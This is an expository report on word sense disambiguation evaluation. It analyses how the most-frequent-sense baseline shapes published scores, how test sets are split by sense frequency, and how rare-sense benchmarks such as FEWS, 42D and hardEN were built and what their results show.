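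Before the rule can look up a word's most frequent sense, a program has to find the word's dictionary form and part of speech. Preiss and colleagues scored 32% with a crude program for stripping word endings and no information on parts of speech. An automatic tagger and a more careful method of finding dictionary forms raised the score to 56%, and using the correct form and part of speech for every word raised it to 66%. The best system in the competition scored 65.1%, but competitors had to work out the forms and parts of speech themselves.

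The rule does get some help from the sentence. To tell that *plant* is a verb in "She planted the tree", a tagger has to look at the surrounding words or the ending, and knowing it is a verb rules out the senses that mean a factory or a living thing. ALL supplies the dictionary form and part of speech with every item, so a system using the rule can score 65.2% without working them out itself.

The baseline's score also depends on the training corpus. Raganato and colleagues added OMSTI, a collection of about 900,000 automatically labelled words, to SemCor. Choosing each word's most frequent sense in the combined data scored 62.9 on ALL, down from 64.8 with SemCor alone. IMS, a classifier that uses the words around the target, improved only from 68.4 to 68.8. Its lead over the baseline grew by 2.3 points, but 1.9 of those came from the drop in the baseline's score. Comparing both versions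 of IMS with the same baseline would avoid this problem.

### How the baseline gets into other systems' scores

McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 2007 that most leading systems defaulted to a word's first sense when the context gave too little information for a better choice. This is sensible if the aim is to label as many words correctly as possible, but it means that part of such a system's score is the baseline's score on the words for which it defaulted to the first sense.

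Preiss and colleagues trained a classifier on SemCor and other labelled sentences, and designed it to answer only when it found strong evidence for a sense. In the Senseval-3 all-words test, it answered 10.4% of the items, with 62.2% precision but only 6.5% recall. When they filled in the other answers with the most frequent sense, recall rose to 58.9%. The baseline, which chooses the most frequent sense for every item, scored 58.4%. About 52.4 of the combined system's 58.9 points therefore came from choosing the most frequent sense, and the classifier's answers added half a point to the baseline score, or roughly ten items out of two thousand.

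The same reasoning applies to any system that falls back on the rule. Its answers match the baseline's on those items, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the rest. If the system answers a share *c* of the test without the rule, its lead on that share is its overall lead divided by *c*. Babelfy scored 65.5 on ALL and was the only system without sense-labelled training data in Raganato and colleagues' comparison to beat the first sense. It used the first sense for 63% of the items, so its overall lead of 0.3 points becomes about 0.8 points on the other 37%.

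UKB also searches a network of senses but never falls back on the first sense, and its better version scored 57.5. A fair comparison of how well Babelfy and UKB use context would need both systems' scores with the fallback or both without it, so the eight-point difference doesn't show that Babelfy uses context better.

Fallback can even account for an entire result. Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a simple classifier on BERT's representations of words in context and tested it separately on words that never occur in SemCor. For each of these words, the classifier fell back on WordNet's first sense, so it scored 84.9, the same as the first-sense baseline.

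## What appears when a test set is split by sense frequency?

A single score combines results on items that the most-frequent-sense (MFS) baseline gets right and items it gets wrong, so some researchers report the two groups separately. An item is an MFS item if its gold label is the word's most frequent sense, and an LFS item otherwise. The split needs no new test items or labels, because researchers score the system's existing answers on each subset.

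The split depends on what counts as the most frequent sense. The main studies of ALL use WordNet's first sense, but SemCor's counts or another dictionary's ordering would put some items in the other subset. Words with only one sense always fall in the MFS subset. They make up 28% of that subset in ALL, so every system's score on it includes many items that need no disambiguation. Under Maru and colleagues' rule, items with several accepted labels also count as MFS items if one of the labels is the first sense.

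Researchers also split test sets by whether the training data contain the gold label. *Embryo* never occurs in SemCor, so it is a zero-shot word and all its senses are zero-shot senses. *Plant* occurs in SemCor, but five of its ten senses do not, and these are zero-shot senses of a known word. A classifier trained on SemCor falls back on a default for *embryo*, but for *plant* it tends to pick one of the five senses in its training data, even when the right answer is one of the other five.

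An LFS item can involve a common meaning. *Plant*, for example, has two common senses, and every use of the less common one counts as an LFS item.

### Competition systems before BERT

*Addressing the MFS Bias in WSD Systems* (Postma, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2016) reported the average recall of the systems entered in five all-words competitions, from Senseval-2 to SemEval-2013. In all five, recall was far higher on the MFS items than on the LFS items, partly because the MFS items included words with only one sense.

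Postma and colleagues gave two reasons for the low scores on LFS items. A system may choose the most frequent sense when another is right. Or it may correctly reject the most frequent sense but pick the wrong alternative, probably because it has seen few examples of the alternatives.

On the SemEval-2013 items whose correct sense is not the most frequent one (LFS items), UKB, which searches a network of senses, was right 25.3% of the time. It chose the most frequent sense 60.5% of the time and some other wrong sense about 14% of the time. IMS, a classifier trained on labelled text, was right 20.9% of the time, chose the most frequent sense 56.3% of the time and chose some other wrong sense about 23% of the time. Choosing the most frequent sense therefore accounted for about 80% of UKB's errors on these items and about 70% of IMS's.

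Postma and colleagues then tested how well UKB would perform if it never chose the most frequent sense when that sense was wrong. Whenever UKB had chosen that sense for an LFS item, they replaced its answer with its highest-confidence alternative. Recall on the LFS items rose from 25% to 57%, and overall recall rose from 66% to 78%. The replacement was right only about half the time, so UKB still missed 43% of the LFS items.

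No real system has access to whether the gold label is the most frequent sense (MFS), so a separate program was trained to predict this from the system's confidence in the MFS and properties of the word, such as its part of speech and number of senses. If the program predicted a less frequent sense (LFS) and the system had chosen the MFS, the system's second choice replaced it. This raised LFS recall by 6 to 11 points in tests on SemEval-2013 and SemEval-2015. UKB's overall recall rose by 0.2 and 1.0 points, but IMS's fell by 1.2 and 2.2 because it lost more correct answers on MFS items than it gained on LFS items.

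### Frozen BERT and BEM

In 2020, Blevins and Zettlemoyer used the split to find where their gloss-based system, BEM, improved on earlier ones. They compared it with EWISE, an earlier system that also uses glosses, and with frozen BERT, their simple classifier on top of an unchanged BERT.

| System | MFS items | LFS items | Zero-shot words | Zero-shot senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet's first sense | 100.0 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 53.9 |
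| EWISE | 93.5 | 31.2 | 91.0 | not reported |
| Frozen BERT | 94.9 | 37.0 | 84.9 | 53.6 |
| BEM | 94.1 | 52.6 | 91.2 | 68.9 |

BEM scored 79.0 on ALL, and frozen BERT scored 73.7. BEM's whole lead came from the LFS items, where it was 15.6 points better. On the MFS items it was 0.8 points worse. A second version of BEM, trained to give each sense equal weight, scored even higher on the LFS items but lower overall.

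Learning from glosses probably explains much of BEM's advantage. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that training BERT further as an ordinary sense classifier did not improve on the frozen version. Freezing BEM's gloss encoder during training lowered its SemEval-2007 score by 6.4 points, while freezing the encoder that reads the sentence lowered it by 4.4. BEM also needed only about five examples per sense to match frozen BERT trained on all of SemCor, which should help with senses that have few examples. But access to glosses is not enough, since EWISE also uses them and did worse on LFS items than frozen BERT, which doesn't use glosses. EWISE read the sentence with an older kind of network, and its gloss representations stayed fixed while it learned to disambiguate.

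The zero-shot scores are high partly because many of the items are easy. Raganato and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 91.5, which implies that about 620 items in ALL have words that never occur in SemCor. Maru and colleagues counted 448 monosemous items among those whose gold label is absent from SemCor. If a word's only sense is absent from SemCor, the word is absent too, so nearly three quarters of the zero-shot word items have only one possible answer.

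Frozen BERT's classifier had no examples of the zero-shot senses. Most of its score on them comes from single-sense words and the fallback to WordNet's first sense. Always choosing the first sense scores 53.9 on these items, so the most frequent sense is the correct answer for more than half of them. A high score on zero-shot senses therefore doesn't necessarily show that a system can recognise less frequent senses.

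Blevins and Zettlemoyer seem to have divided MFS from LFS items slightly differently from Maru and colleagues. Under the accuracy identity, BEM's scores imply an MFS share of (79.0 − 52.6) / (94.1 − 52.6), or 63.6%, and frozen BERT's imply 63.4%. EWISE's scores, which its developers had reported earlier, imply 65.2%, matching Maru and colleagues' count. The difference between 63.6% and 65.2% is roughly 120 items.

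These may be items with several accepted labels, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer could have placed in the LFS subset even when one label was the first sense. If BEM got nearly all of them right, that would explain why it scores 52.6 on their LFS items and 50.5 on Maru and colleagues'. But the first-sense rule would also get those items right, and its LFS score in the table is zero, which doesn't fit this explanation. Whatever the cause, Blevins and Zettlemoyer's claim that BEM made 31.1% fewer errors than earlier work on LFS items probably compares slightly different sets. With Maru and colleagues' score for BEM, it makes about 28% fewer errors than EWISE.

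### Seven systems with similar scores on MFS items

Maru and colleagues tested seven systems on the same split, which shows most clearly what the total score leaves out. Three of the systems, BEM, ESCHER and SyntagRank, were introduced earlier in this report. GlossBERT takes the sentence together with one gloss at a time and predicts whether they match. ARES compares the word's vector with a stored vector for each sense, and EWISER is a classifier that also uses the links between senses in WordNet. Generationary was trained to generate definitions, partly from dictionaries other than WordNet, and can use this ability to choose among listed senses.

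Maru and colleagues did not report scores for the MFS items, but these can be calculated from their other results. For example, Generationary scored 76.3 on ALL, or about 5,534 of 7,253 items correct, and 48.4 on the LFS items, or about 1,222 of 2,525. The remaining 4,312 correct answers must be among the 4,728 MFS items, which gives an accuracy of 91.2% on those items.

| System | ALL | MFS items (calculated) | LFS items | Senses absent from SemCor |
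|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | 80.7 | 94.3 | 55.2 | 75.0 |
| BEM | 79.0 | 94.2 | 50.5 | 67.1 |
| EWISER | 78.3 | 93.9 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| ARES | 77.9 | 92.7 | 50.1 | 65.3 |
| GlossBERT | 76.9 | 93.9 | 45.0 | 62.2 |
| Generationary | 76.3 | 91.2 | 48.4 | 68.6 |
| SyntagRank | 71.7 | 94.2 | 29.5 | 61.0 |

The best and worst systems are about three points apart on the MFS items but almost 26 points apart on the LFS items, where even the best system gets only a little more than half right.

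The split also changes the ranking. GlossBERT beats Generationary by 0.6 points on ALL but trails it by 3.4 on the LFS items. On senses absent from SemCor, Generationary ranks second, up from sixth on ALL. Maru and colleagues took this as support for training on definitions, including those from outside WordNet. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra dictionaries from the effect of the method.

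The last column understates the differences because 448 of its 1,138 items have only one possible answer. Without these, ESCHER would get about 59% right, Generationary 48%, BEM 46%, GlossBERT 38% and SyntagRank 36%. GlossBERT leads SyntagRank by only about two points on the remaining items, compared with 15.5 on the LFS items. SyntagRank doesn't train on SemCor, so its accuracy suffers less when SemCor lacks a sense.

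These results are for systems from 2019 to 2021. Philippov and colleagues have since retrained BEM and ESCHER on a version of SemCor relabelled by newer language models, which raised both systems' overall scores by several points. The best language models now score about 95% on corrected test labels.

### When the first sense is a poor guide to frequency

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation with Unified Sense Representation*, made a similar split in Italian, Spanish, French and German, using the first sense in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that combines WordNet with other sources. Their system is a multilingual version of BEM that compares words in any of the languages with English glosses. They trained it on sentences automatically labelled with senses.

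One version of the system scored between 63.5 and 75.8 across six test sets on items whose gold label was not BabelNet's first sense. Its total scores imply an accuracy of about 80% to 88% on the first-sense items. The gap was therefore between 7 and 22 points, compared with nearly 44 for BEM in English.

BabelNet's first sense was right for only 39% to 60% of the items outside German, so it is probably a poor guide to which sense is most frequent in those languages. When a word's most common sense is not listed first, its uses are counted among the less frequent senses and make that group easier. The smaller gaps outside German therefore don't show that the system handles less frequent senses better in those languages. The German result fits this explanation, because the first sense was right for 77% of the items and the gap was the largest. But the German test also had only about two candidate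 senses per item, which makes it hard to compare with the others.

### Less frequent senses that are not rare

Postma and colleagues gave the ranks of the gold labels for two competitions. The correct answer was one of the word's first three senses for 90% of items in SemEval-2013 and 80% in SemEval-2015. About three quarters of the LFS items in the 2013 test, and around half in the 2015 test, therefore had the word's second or third sense. An average over all LFS items is a poor measure of accuracy on senses much further down the list.

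Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, grouped items by their sense's share of the word's uses, with a cutoff at 25%. If a word's three senses account for 40%, 35% and 25% of its uses, the last two are less frequent than the first, but neither falls below the cutoff. If a word has many senses, even the most frequent one could fall below it.

Gessler and Schneider tested how well language models separate senses without training them to choose a sense from a list. They took a word in one sentence and ranked other sentences containing the same word by the similarity of the model's vectors for it. A good ranking puts sentences with the same sense near the top. One search used *pull* in "pull off another million before lunch". Only 5 of the 78 uses of *pull* in the collection had the same sense, and BERT ranked them 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st.

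The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when sentences with the right sense rank earlier. The table gives results for nouns and verbs that occur fewer than 500 times in the collection.

| Ranking method | Sense has under 25% of the word's uses | Sense has at least 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 |
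| Best possible order | 82.0 | 93.9 |

Even a random order scores 62.4 on the more common senses, because many of the sentences have the right sense anyway. The MFS baseline has the same advantage in an ordinary test. The models differ much more on the rarer senses, where BERT leads RoBERTa by 8.7 points, compared with 3.5 on the more common ones. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and usually does better on general language tests, so those tests were a poor predictor of how well it separates rare senses.

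This grouping still leaves out the rarest senses. Gessler and Schneider dropped any sense with fewer than five examples in the collection because its results would have been too noisy.

### Do systems choose the commonest sense too often?

Maru and colleagues counted how often each system chose WordNet's first sense, because low accuracy on LFS items does not show which wrong answers a system gives. That sense is an accepted answer for 65.2% of the items in ALL, but the systems chose it for 69.0% (Generationary) to 81.1% (SyntagRank) of them.

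These counts and the accuracy figures together give an estimate of what each system chose on the LFS items. SyntagRank chose the first sense about 5,882 times and was right on about 4,455 MFS items. If all those correct answers were first senses, it also chose the first sense on about 1,427 LFS items, or 57% of them. The estimates for the first sense are slightly low because some MFS items also accept another answer.

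| System | First sense chosen, all items | LFS items: right | LFS items: first sense chosen (estimate) | LFS items: another wrong sense (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntagRank | 81.1% | 29.5% | 57% | 14% |
| GlossBERT | 74.8% | 45.0% | 39% | 16% |
| EWISER | 72.7% | 49.0% | 33% | 18% |
| BEM | 72.6% | 50.5% | 32% | 17% |
| ARES | 71.3% | 50.1% | 31% | 19% |
| ESCHER | 71.2% | 55.2% | 28% | 17% |
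| Generationary | 69.0% | 48.4% | 27% | 24% |

ESCHER wrongly chose the first sense about half as often as SyntagRank, but it chose other wrong senses slightly more often. Its advantage on the LFS items therefore comes from choosing the first sense less. That alone is not sufficient, since Generationary chose the first sense least often of all the systems but chose other wrong senses most often.

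SyntagRank had the strongest bias toward the first sense, even though it was not trained on sense labels. Maru and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a word's most frequent sense may be better connected in networks such as WordNet. A program that follows those connections could be biased toward frequent senses without using frequency data.

A system that maximises accuracy can choose the most common sense more often than it occurs, even when its probability estimates are sensible. Suppose that in each of 100 sentences, the evidence leaves a 60% chance of the first sense and a 40% chance of the second. The system can expect the most correct answers if it chooses the first sense every time, although it will be right only about 60 times. But unclear evidence doesn't explain some errors. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind", ESCHER chose moving air, WordNet's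 first sense of *wind*, over a force that influences events.

Maru and colleagues also looked at the 541 items that all seven systems got wrong. The systems chose the first sense for 63% to 80% of these items, but it was an accepted answer for only 2%. The way the items were selected exaggerates this contrast. An item whose right answer is the first sense gets into this group only if all seven systems reject that sense, which rarely happens. The group would therefore consist mainly of LFS items even if the systems had only a mild preference for first senses. Wrong labels are also a problem, since a linguist who reviewed 500 of these items left fewer than half of the labels unchanged. The excess across the whole ALL dataset is better evidence of the preference. Maru and colleagues later built a separate test set, hardEN, from items that every system missed after the labels had been corrected.

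The systems also preferred senses that occur in SemCor, though this is harder to see in the totals. Among words with more than one sense, about 11.6% of the gold labels are senses absent from SemCor, but the systems chose such senses for roughly 6% to 10% of the items.

### A measure of bias towards one sense

Overall counts can hide biases that differ from word to word. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, proposed a measure for individual words. Let *N*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number of test items whose gold label is sense *i*, and *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> the number of those items for which the system wrongly chose sense *j*. The bias towards sense *j* is

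*B*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> / *N*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the sum covers every sense *i* other than *j*. The word's overall bias is the largest of these values.

For example, suppose a word has 90 test items with sense A and 10 with sense B. A system mistakes nine of the A items for B and four of the B items for A. It wrongly chooses B more often than A, but the bias towards B is 9/90, or 0.1, and the bias towards A is 4/10, or 0.4. The word's bias is therefore 0.4, although the system is right 87% of the time. A rule that always answers A would have a bias of 1. With three senses, the same rule would have a bias of 2, so values for words with different numbers of senses are not directly comparable.

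Loureiro and colleagues used the measure on 20 nouns with clearly distinct meanings, such as *apple* (the fruit or the company). They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole BERT model to choose among the senses, with a nearest-neighbour method, which leaves BERT unchanged and picks the sense whose training examples have the average vector most similar to the word's vector in the test sentence. Every sense of a word had the same number of training examples, so any bias could not have come from an uneven training set.

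| Training examples per sense | Fine-tuning | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

The bias roughly halved at each step. Loureiro and colleagues suggested that the remaining bias came partly from BERT's original training on unlabelled text, where some meanings are much more common than others. For instance, with few examples, BERT tended to label *java* as the programming language rather than the island.

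Chance also strongly affects the results when there is only one example per sense. In three fine-tuning runs, the system mistook the machine sense of *crane* for the bird in 12%, 25% and 72% of cases. With the nearest-neighbour method, nearly all the errors on *apple* went in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the third. A stable preference learned from ordinary text would not reverse between runs, so the one-example figures probably overstate how much bias BERT acquired in its original training.

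An uneven training set need not leave a large gap between frequent and rare senses if there is enough labelled data. Loureiro and colleagues also trained on the natural mix of senses and compared results on each word's most and least frequent senses. With 1% of the training sentences, or about a dozen per word, fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 91.9 on the most frequent sense and 52.1 on the least frequent. With all the sentences, an average of 1,160 per word, the figures were 98.0 and 91.0. The nearest-neighbour method scored 91.6 on the least frequent sense with only 1% of the data. However, these results are for 20 nouns with easily separated meanings, and SemCor has far fewer examples for most words.

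## How are test sets of rare senses built?

Splitting ALL by frequency leaves few items for the rarest senses. In *FEWS*, Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer (2021) counted only about 800 distinct senses with no examples in SemCor (zero-shot senses) in the benchmark's development and test sets, and about as many with one to three examples. Excluding words with only one sense, ALL has 690 zero-shot items, enough to measure a score near 50% to within about four percentage points.

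Splitting an existing test set also keeps its old texts and labels. The most recent texts in ALL come from a 2015 competition, and Maru and colleagues worried that better scores might partly reflect overfitting, because researchers had been improving their systems against the same items for years. Researchers have therefore built new sets from dictionary quotations (FEWS), freshly labelled text (42D) and items that existing systems get wrong (hardEN).

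### FEWS: quotations from a dictionary

Blevins and colleagues took their examples from Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers. Each example appears under a definition, which serves as its sense label, so the researchers did not have to pay annotators. In one example, "I liked my friend's last status", the correct sense of *like* is to show support for something on the internet by marking it with a vote.

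They first extracted the definitions and examples for English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They discarded examples with no marked target word, examples whose marked word looked too different from the dictionary form, and fragments too short to give useful context. This left 254,506 labelled examples. Removing words with only one sense left 121,459 examples covering 71,391 senses, more than twice as many as SemCor covers.

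About 93% of the extracted examples are quotations that contributors found in existing text. Contributors wrote the rest to illustrate a meaning, and Blevins and colleagues kept these out of the development and test sets. Each of those sets has 10,000 quotations, one for each of 10,000 senses, so every sense has the same weight in the score. Half of these senses had only one example in the whole collection. Using that example for evaluation leaves none for training, so these senses are zero-shot. The other half are few-shot, and those in the development set have two training examples on average and at most 12.

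| Method | All test items | Few-shot senses | Zero-shot senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense in the training data | 25.7 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| Frozen BERT classifier | 36.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Gloss with the most words in common with the context | 39.1 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| BEM, trained only on SemCor | 57.4 | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| BEM, trained on FEWS | 72.8 | 79.1 | 66.5 |

The baseline scores zero on zero-shot senses because it can only choose a sense that occurs in the training data. With about five candidate senses per word, random guessing would get roughly a fifth of these items right. On the few-shot senses, the baseline gets about half right. Blevins and colleagues concluded that the dictionary's examples are less evenly spread over senses than they had expected. Another likely reason is that the training data contain fewer than two senses per word on average, so the baseline often has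 few senses to choose from.

The frozen BERT classifier has the same problem with zero-shot senses. It scores 31 points higher than simple word matching on the few-shot senses but three points lower overall, because word matching can use the glosses of zero-shot senses. The total score on FEWS therefore depends heavily on whether a system can use glosses.

BEM can predict zero-shot senses, but after training on FEWS it scored 12.6 points lower on them than on few-shot senses. The zero-shot items do not seem to be inherently harder, because BEM scored almost the same on both sets when it was trained only on SemCor, with no FEWS examples. The gap therefore comes mostly from the training examples that few-shot senses have.

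To estimate human performance, Blevins and colleagues gave three native English speakers the same 300 development items, 150 with few-shot senses and 150 with zero-shot senses. The speakers scored between 77.0% and 84.7%, with an average of 80.1%, and did about equally well on both halves. BEM scored 73.0% on these items. It matched the human average on the few-shot senses (80.7% against 80.4%), so its whole deficit came from the zero-shot senses (65.3% against 79.9%). These figures are rough because each half was small. Some of the human "errors" may also be faults in the labels. Blevins and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers can be inconsistent and that fine distinctions between senses are subjective.

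Dictionary quotations may differ from ordinary text. Editors look for quotations that show a meaning clearly, which could make the test items easier than typical uses of the same sense. But many senses in FEWS have tags such as "archaic" or "literary", and old or literary sentences may be harder for a system trained on modern text. The published results do not show which effect is larger. Language models trained on web pages may also have seen the answers, because Wiktionary shows each quotation next to its definition.

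A sense is "zero-shot" in FEWS when Wiktionary's contributors supplied only one usable example of it, which could easily happen even with a meaning that is common in English. FEWS is a good test of whether a system can learn a sense from a definition and very few examples. Its scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, where common senses account for most uses.

### 42D: ordinary text labelled by hand

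Maru and colleagues built 42D from the British National Corpus. They wanted rare senses from many subjects, so they used the 42 subject domains in BabelNet, each with its own list of associated words.

A program cut the corpus into passages of fewer than 250 words and punctuation marks, and assigned each passage to the domain with the largest number of distinct words in it. It counted only words that belong to more than one domain, so that the passages would contain ambiguous vocabulary. A linguist then checked that the top passage for each domain was normal, fluent prose. A list of countries, for example, would score highly for geography but make a poor test.

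The linguist labelled every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in the 42 chosen passages, allowing more than one sense where appropriate. Maru and colleagues then removed the easier items, leaving only those with a sense that is not WordNet's first and does not occur in SemCor. The most frequent sense baseline therefore scores zero, as does any classifier that can choose only senses it has seen in SemCor.

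This procedure selects items by their sense, not by how any system performed on them, so it gives no system an automatic disadvantage beyond those two conditions. But it takes a lot of hand-labelling. The 42 passages contain about 8,700 words and punctuation marks, and only 370 items met the conditions. At that rate, a set as large as the FEWS test set would require hand-labelling about 236,000 words and punctuation marks.

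| System | ALL_NEW items, old labels | ALL_NEW items, corrected labels | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | 78.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 |
| BEM | 76.2 | 79.5 | 47.8 |
| EWISER | 76.0 | 79.2 | 40.8 |
| ARES | 75.5 | 79.0 | 37.8 |
| GlossBERT | 74.4 | 77.4 | 41.9 |
| Generationary | 73.1 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| SyntagRank | 66.9 | 68.5 | 28.1 |

All seven systems did far worse on 42D than on ALL_NEW. ESCHER still came first, but Generationary rose from sixth to second and ARES fell from fourth to sixth. The set is so small that small differences in score mean little. Generationary beat BEM by only four items, and ESCHER's score has a margin of error of about five points either way. There are also only about nine items per passage, which is too few to tell which subjects are hardest.

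A second linguist labelled the whole set without seeing the first linguist's answers, and the two agreed on 79.6% of the items. ESCHER scored about 25 points below that rate, so doubtful labels cannot explain most of its errors. Doubtful labels matter more for newer systems that score close to 80%.

Published figures for 42D are not always comparable. For ESCHER, *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) lists 58.9, while the table gives 54.1. Both results come from Maru and colleagues, but the first gives every sense equal weight and the second gives every item equal weight.

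### Correcting ALL before looking for hard items

Another way to build a difficult test is to collect the items that existing systems get wrong. Maru and colleagues already had 541 items from ALL that none of the seven systems got right. But if seven quite different systems all disagree with a label, the label may be wrong.

They asked a linguist to review the ambiguous items in ALL, apart from those in SemEval-2007. The review included 500 of the shared errors.

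| Linguist's decision | Shared errors (500) | Other items (5,023) |
|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged | 44.6% | 75.4% |
| Another sense is also correct | 20.4% | 8.3% |
| Label has a wrong sense | 17.8% | 7.0% |
| WordNet has no suitable sense | 14.2% | 6.1% |
| Wrong dictionary form or word boundary | 3.0% | 2.9% |

For example, the old label for *ties* in "close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry" was the sense meaning a drawn contest. The linguist changed the accepted senses for 38% of the shared errors (the second and third rows combined), so some of the answers that had counted as errors were probably right. In another 14%, no answer could have been right because the dictionary had no suitable sense.

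The same linguist then corrected the data to produce ALL_NEW, adding senses where several were acceptable, replacing wrong senses, and fixing mistakes in parts of speech, dictionary forms and word boundaries. The linguist also corrected the English environmental texts from SemEval-2010, which gave another 955 items.

Correcting the wrong labels raised the seven systems' scores by 1.6 to 3.6 points on the same items but left their ranking unchanged.

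Maru and colleagues also used the review to propose a new estimate of human performance. Excluding items with technical faults or no suitable sense, the linguist accepted the existing label, with or without adding another, 91.1% of the time. This may overstate how often two people would independently choose the same sense, because the linguist was judging existing labels. However, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* later reported a similar score, 91.25, for an expert who chose senses for 400 random items from ALL_NEW. The lower agreement on 42D is therefore probably because its items are harder for people too.

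### hardEN and softEN: selection by failure

Maru and colleagues next combined ALL_NEW, the corrected SemEval-2010 items and 42D into a pool of 6,242 items. The 476 items that all seven systems got wrong became hardEN, and the other 5,766 became softEN. The linguist had corrected the labels first, so no item ended up in hardEN merely because of a labeling error that the review had caught.

The 2025 study of language models describes hardEN as a subset of ALL_NEW, but hardEN also draws on the other two sources, including 42D. Results on hardEN and 42D are therefore not fully independent. ESCHER got 200 of the 370 items in 42D right, so at most the remaining 170 can be in hardEN.

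hardEN is also not strictly a test of rare senses, since an item qualifies through the systems' errors and not through the frequency of its sense. Hardly any of the shared errors in the original ALL had WordNet's first sense as an accepted answer, but 67% had a sense that occurs in SemCor. Most of these errors therefore involved less frequent senses that the training data did contain.

The seven systems score exactly zero on hardEN because Maru and colleagues chose only items that all seven got wrong. A program that picked senses at random would beat all of them, so its score is a better baseline than zero for judging a new system. Random choice scored about 25% on Philippov and colleagues' corrected version of ALL_NEW, and it may score lower on hardEN if the words there have more senses.

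A new system can also gain on hardEN by making different mistakes from the seven systems used to choose its items. ConSeC, which extends ESCHER, was not one of the seven. Sumanathilaka and colleagues list its hardEN score as 7.35, or 35 correct items. Had Maru and colleagues included ConSeC when they chose the items, those 35 would have gone into softEN and ConSeC would also have scored zero on hardEN. Retraining ESCHER on artificial examples raised its hardEN score from zero to 33.6, while its softEN score fell by more than 20 points.

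GPT-4o and ConSeC score almost the same on ALL_NEW, but GPT-4o scored 45.6 on hardEN, while ConSeC did better on the rest of ALL_NEW. The 2025 study concluded that specialised systems excel on easier cases and fail on the hardest, and that language models are more balanced. Part of that pattern comes from how the items were chosen, because hardEN contains items that ConSeC's close relative ESCHER missed, and removing them leaves a set that favours systems like ConSeC. But GPT-4o also beat ConSeC on 42D, whose items Maru and colleagues did not choose because systems had missed them, so selection does not fully explain GPT-4o's advantage on difficult items.

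softEN has the opposite bias. Maru and colleagues note that ESCHER and EWISER reached at least 85% on it, closer to their new estimate of human performance. But softEN leaves out the 476 items that both systems got wrong, which raises each system's score by about 8% of its value. ESCHER's 86.8 on softEN corresponds to only about 80 on the whole pool.

EWISER's reported softEN score of 85.0 also appears to be a mistake. EWISER scored lower than BEM on all three sources, and both scored zero on hardEN, so it cannot have beaten BEM's 84.5 on softEN. Its scores on the three sources imply about 83.6.

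Some items remained doubtful even after their labels were corrected. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers recheck 363 items from ALL_NEW, choosing items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the corrected label. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 124 items. For 27, at least two could not give an answer, for instance because no listed sense fitted. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.537, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

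These items show that experts often disagree about cases where strong systems are uncertain, although the set is not the same as hardEN. The corrected labels in hardEN rest largely on one linguist's judgement, so some of its items may have no answer that most experts would accept, and a perfect score is probably unrealistic.

### Newer sets

Sumanathilaka and colleagues again used model failure to select items for HardMWSD, a set of 1,205 items in Italian, Spanish, French and German. They kept the items from XL-WSD, an existing multilingual benchmark, that none of their own fine-tuned language models got right. Italian has 479 items and German only 141, so a pooled score gives Italian more than three times as much weight as German.

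The models used for this selection had only three or four billion parameters and were all trained in the same two stages. They probably share more errors than Maru and colleagues' seven systems, which worked in quite different ways. HardMWSD may therefore partly measure how a system differs from these small models. Sumanathilaka and colleagues describe it as a test of rare and difficult cases, but like hardEN, it does not select senses by frequency.

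HardMWSD's creators also report checking how the items' labels correspond to BabelNet's senses, but they do not describe a full relabelling before the selection, like the one done for hardEN. More than half of the labels on ALL's shared errors needed some change, so the labels in HardMWSD should be reviewed in a similar way.

The 2025 study of language models introduced WikiPortal, whose items were chosen without regard to whether earlier systems got them wrong. It has 1,000 news sentences containing more than 5,500 hand-labelled items, with roughly the same mix of parts of speech as ALL_NEW. The researchers made it to check whether language models had done well on older benchmarks by memorising them, and GPT-4o's score was no lower on the new sentences. They did not select items for rare senses, so a total score on WikiPortal still includes many items that the most frequent sense baseline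 gets right. Splitting the set by sense frequency would give new rare-sense items without favouring or penalising any system for its past errors.

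## Can a rare-sense score rise without better disambiguation?

A score on a rare-sense subset is the share of rare uses that a system finds. It doesn't count the common uses that the system wrongly labels as rare, because those are outside the subset.

Suppose a word has two senses, A and B, and 90 of its 100 uses have sense A. A rule that always answers B ignores the surrounding sentence, as the MFS baseline does, yet it scores 100% on the rare subset, where the baseline scores zero. On all 100 uses, the rule scores 10% and the baseline 90%.

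If a word has more than two senses, a rule that avoids the most common one has to choose among the rarer ones and will sometimes choose wrongly. But the rule helps on a set like 42D, which has no items labelled with WordNet's first sense. For a word with three listed senses, a system that never picks the first has a one-in-two chance of guessing right instead of one in three.

### How the prior changes the answer

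Bayes' rule separates what a system learns from the context from what it expects before reading it. The probability of sense *s* in context *c* is

*P*(*s* | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *s*) × *P*(*s*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *P*(*s*) is the prior, or how common the sense is in general. *P*(*c* | *s*) is the evidence, or how likely this context is when the word has that sense.

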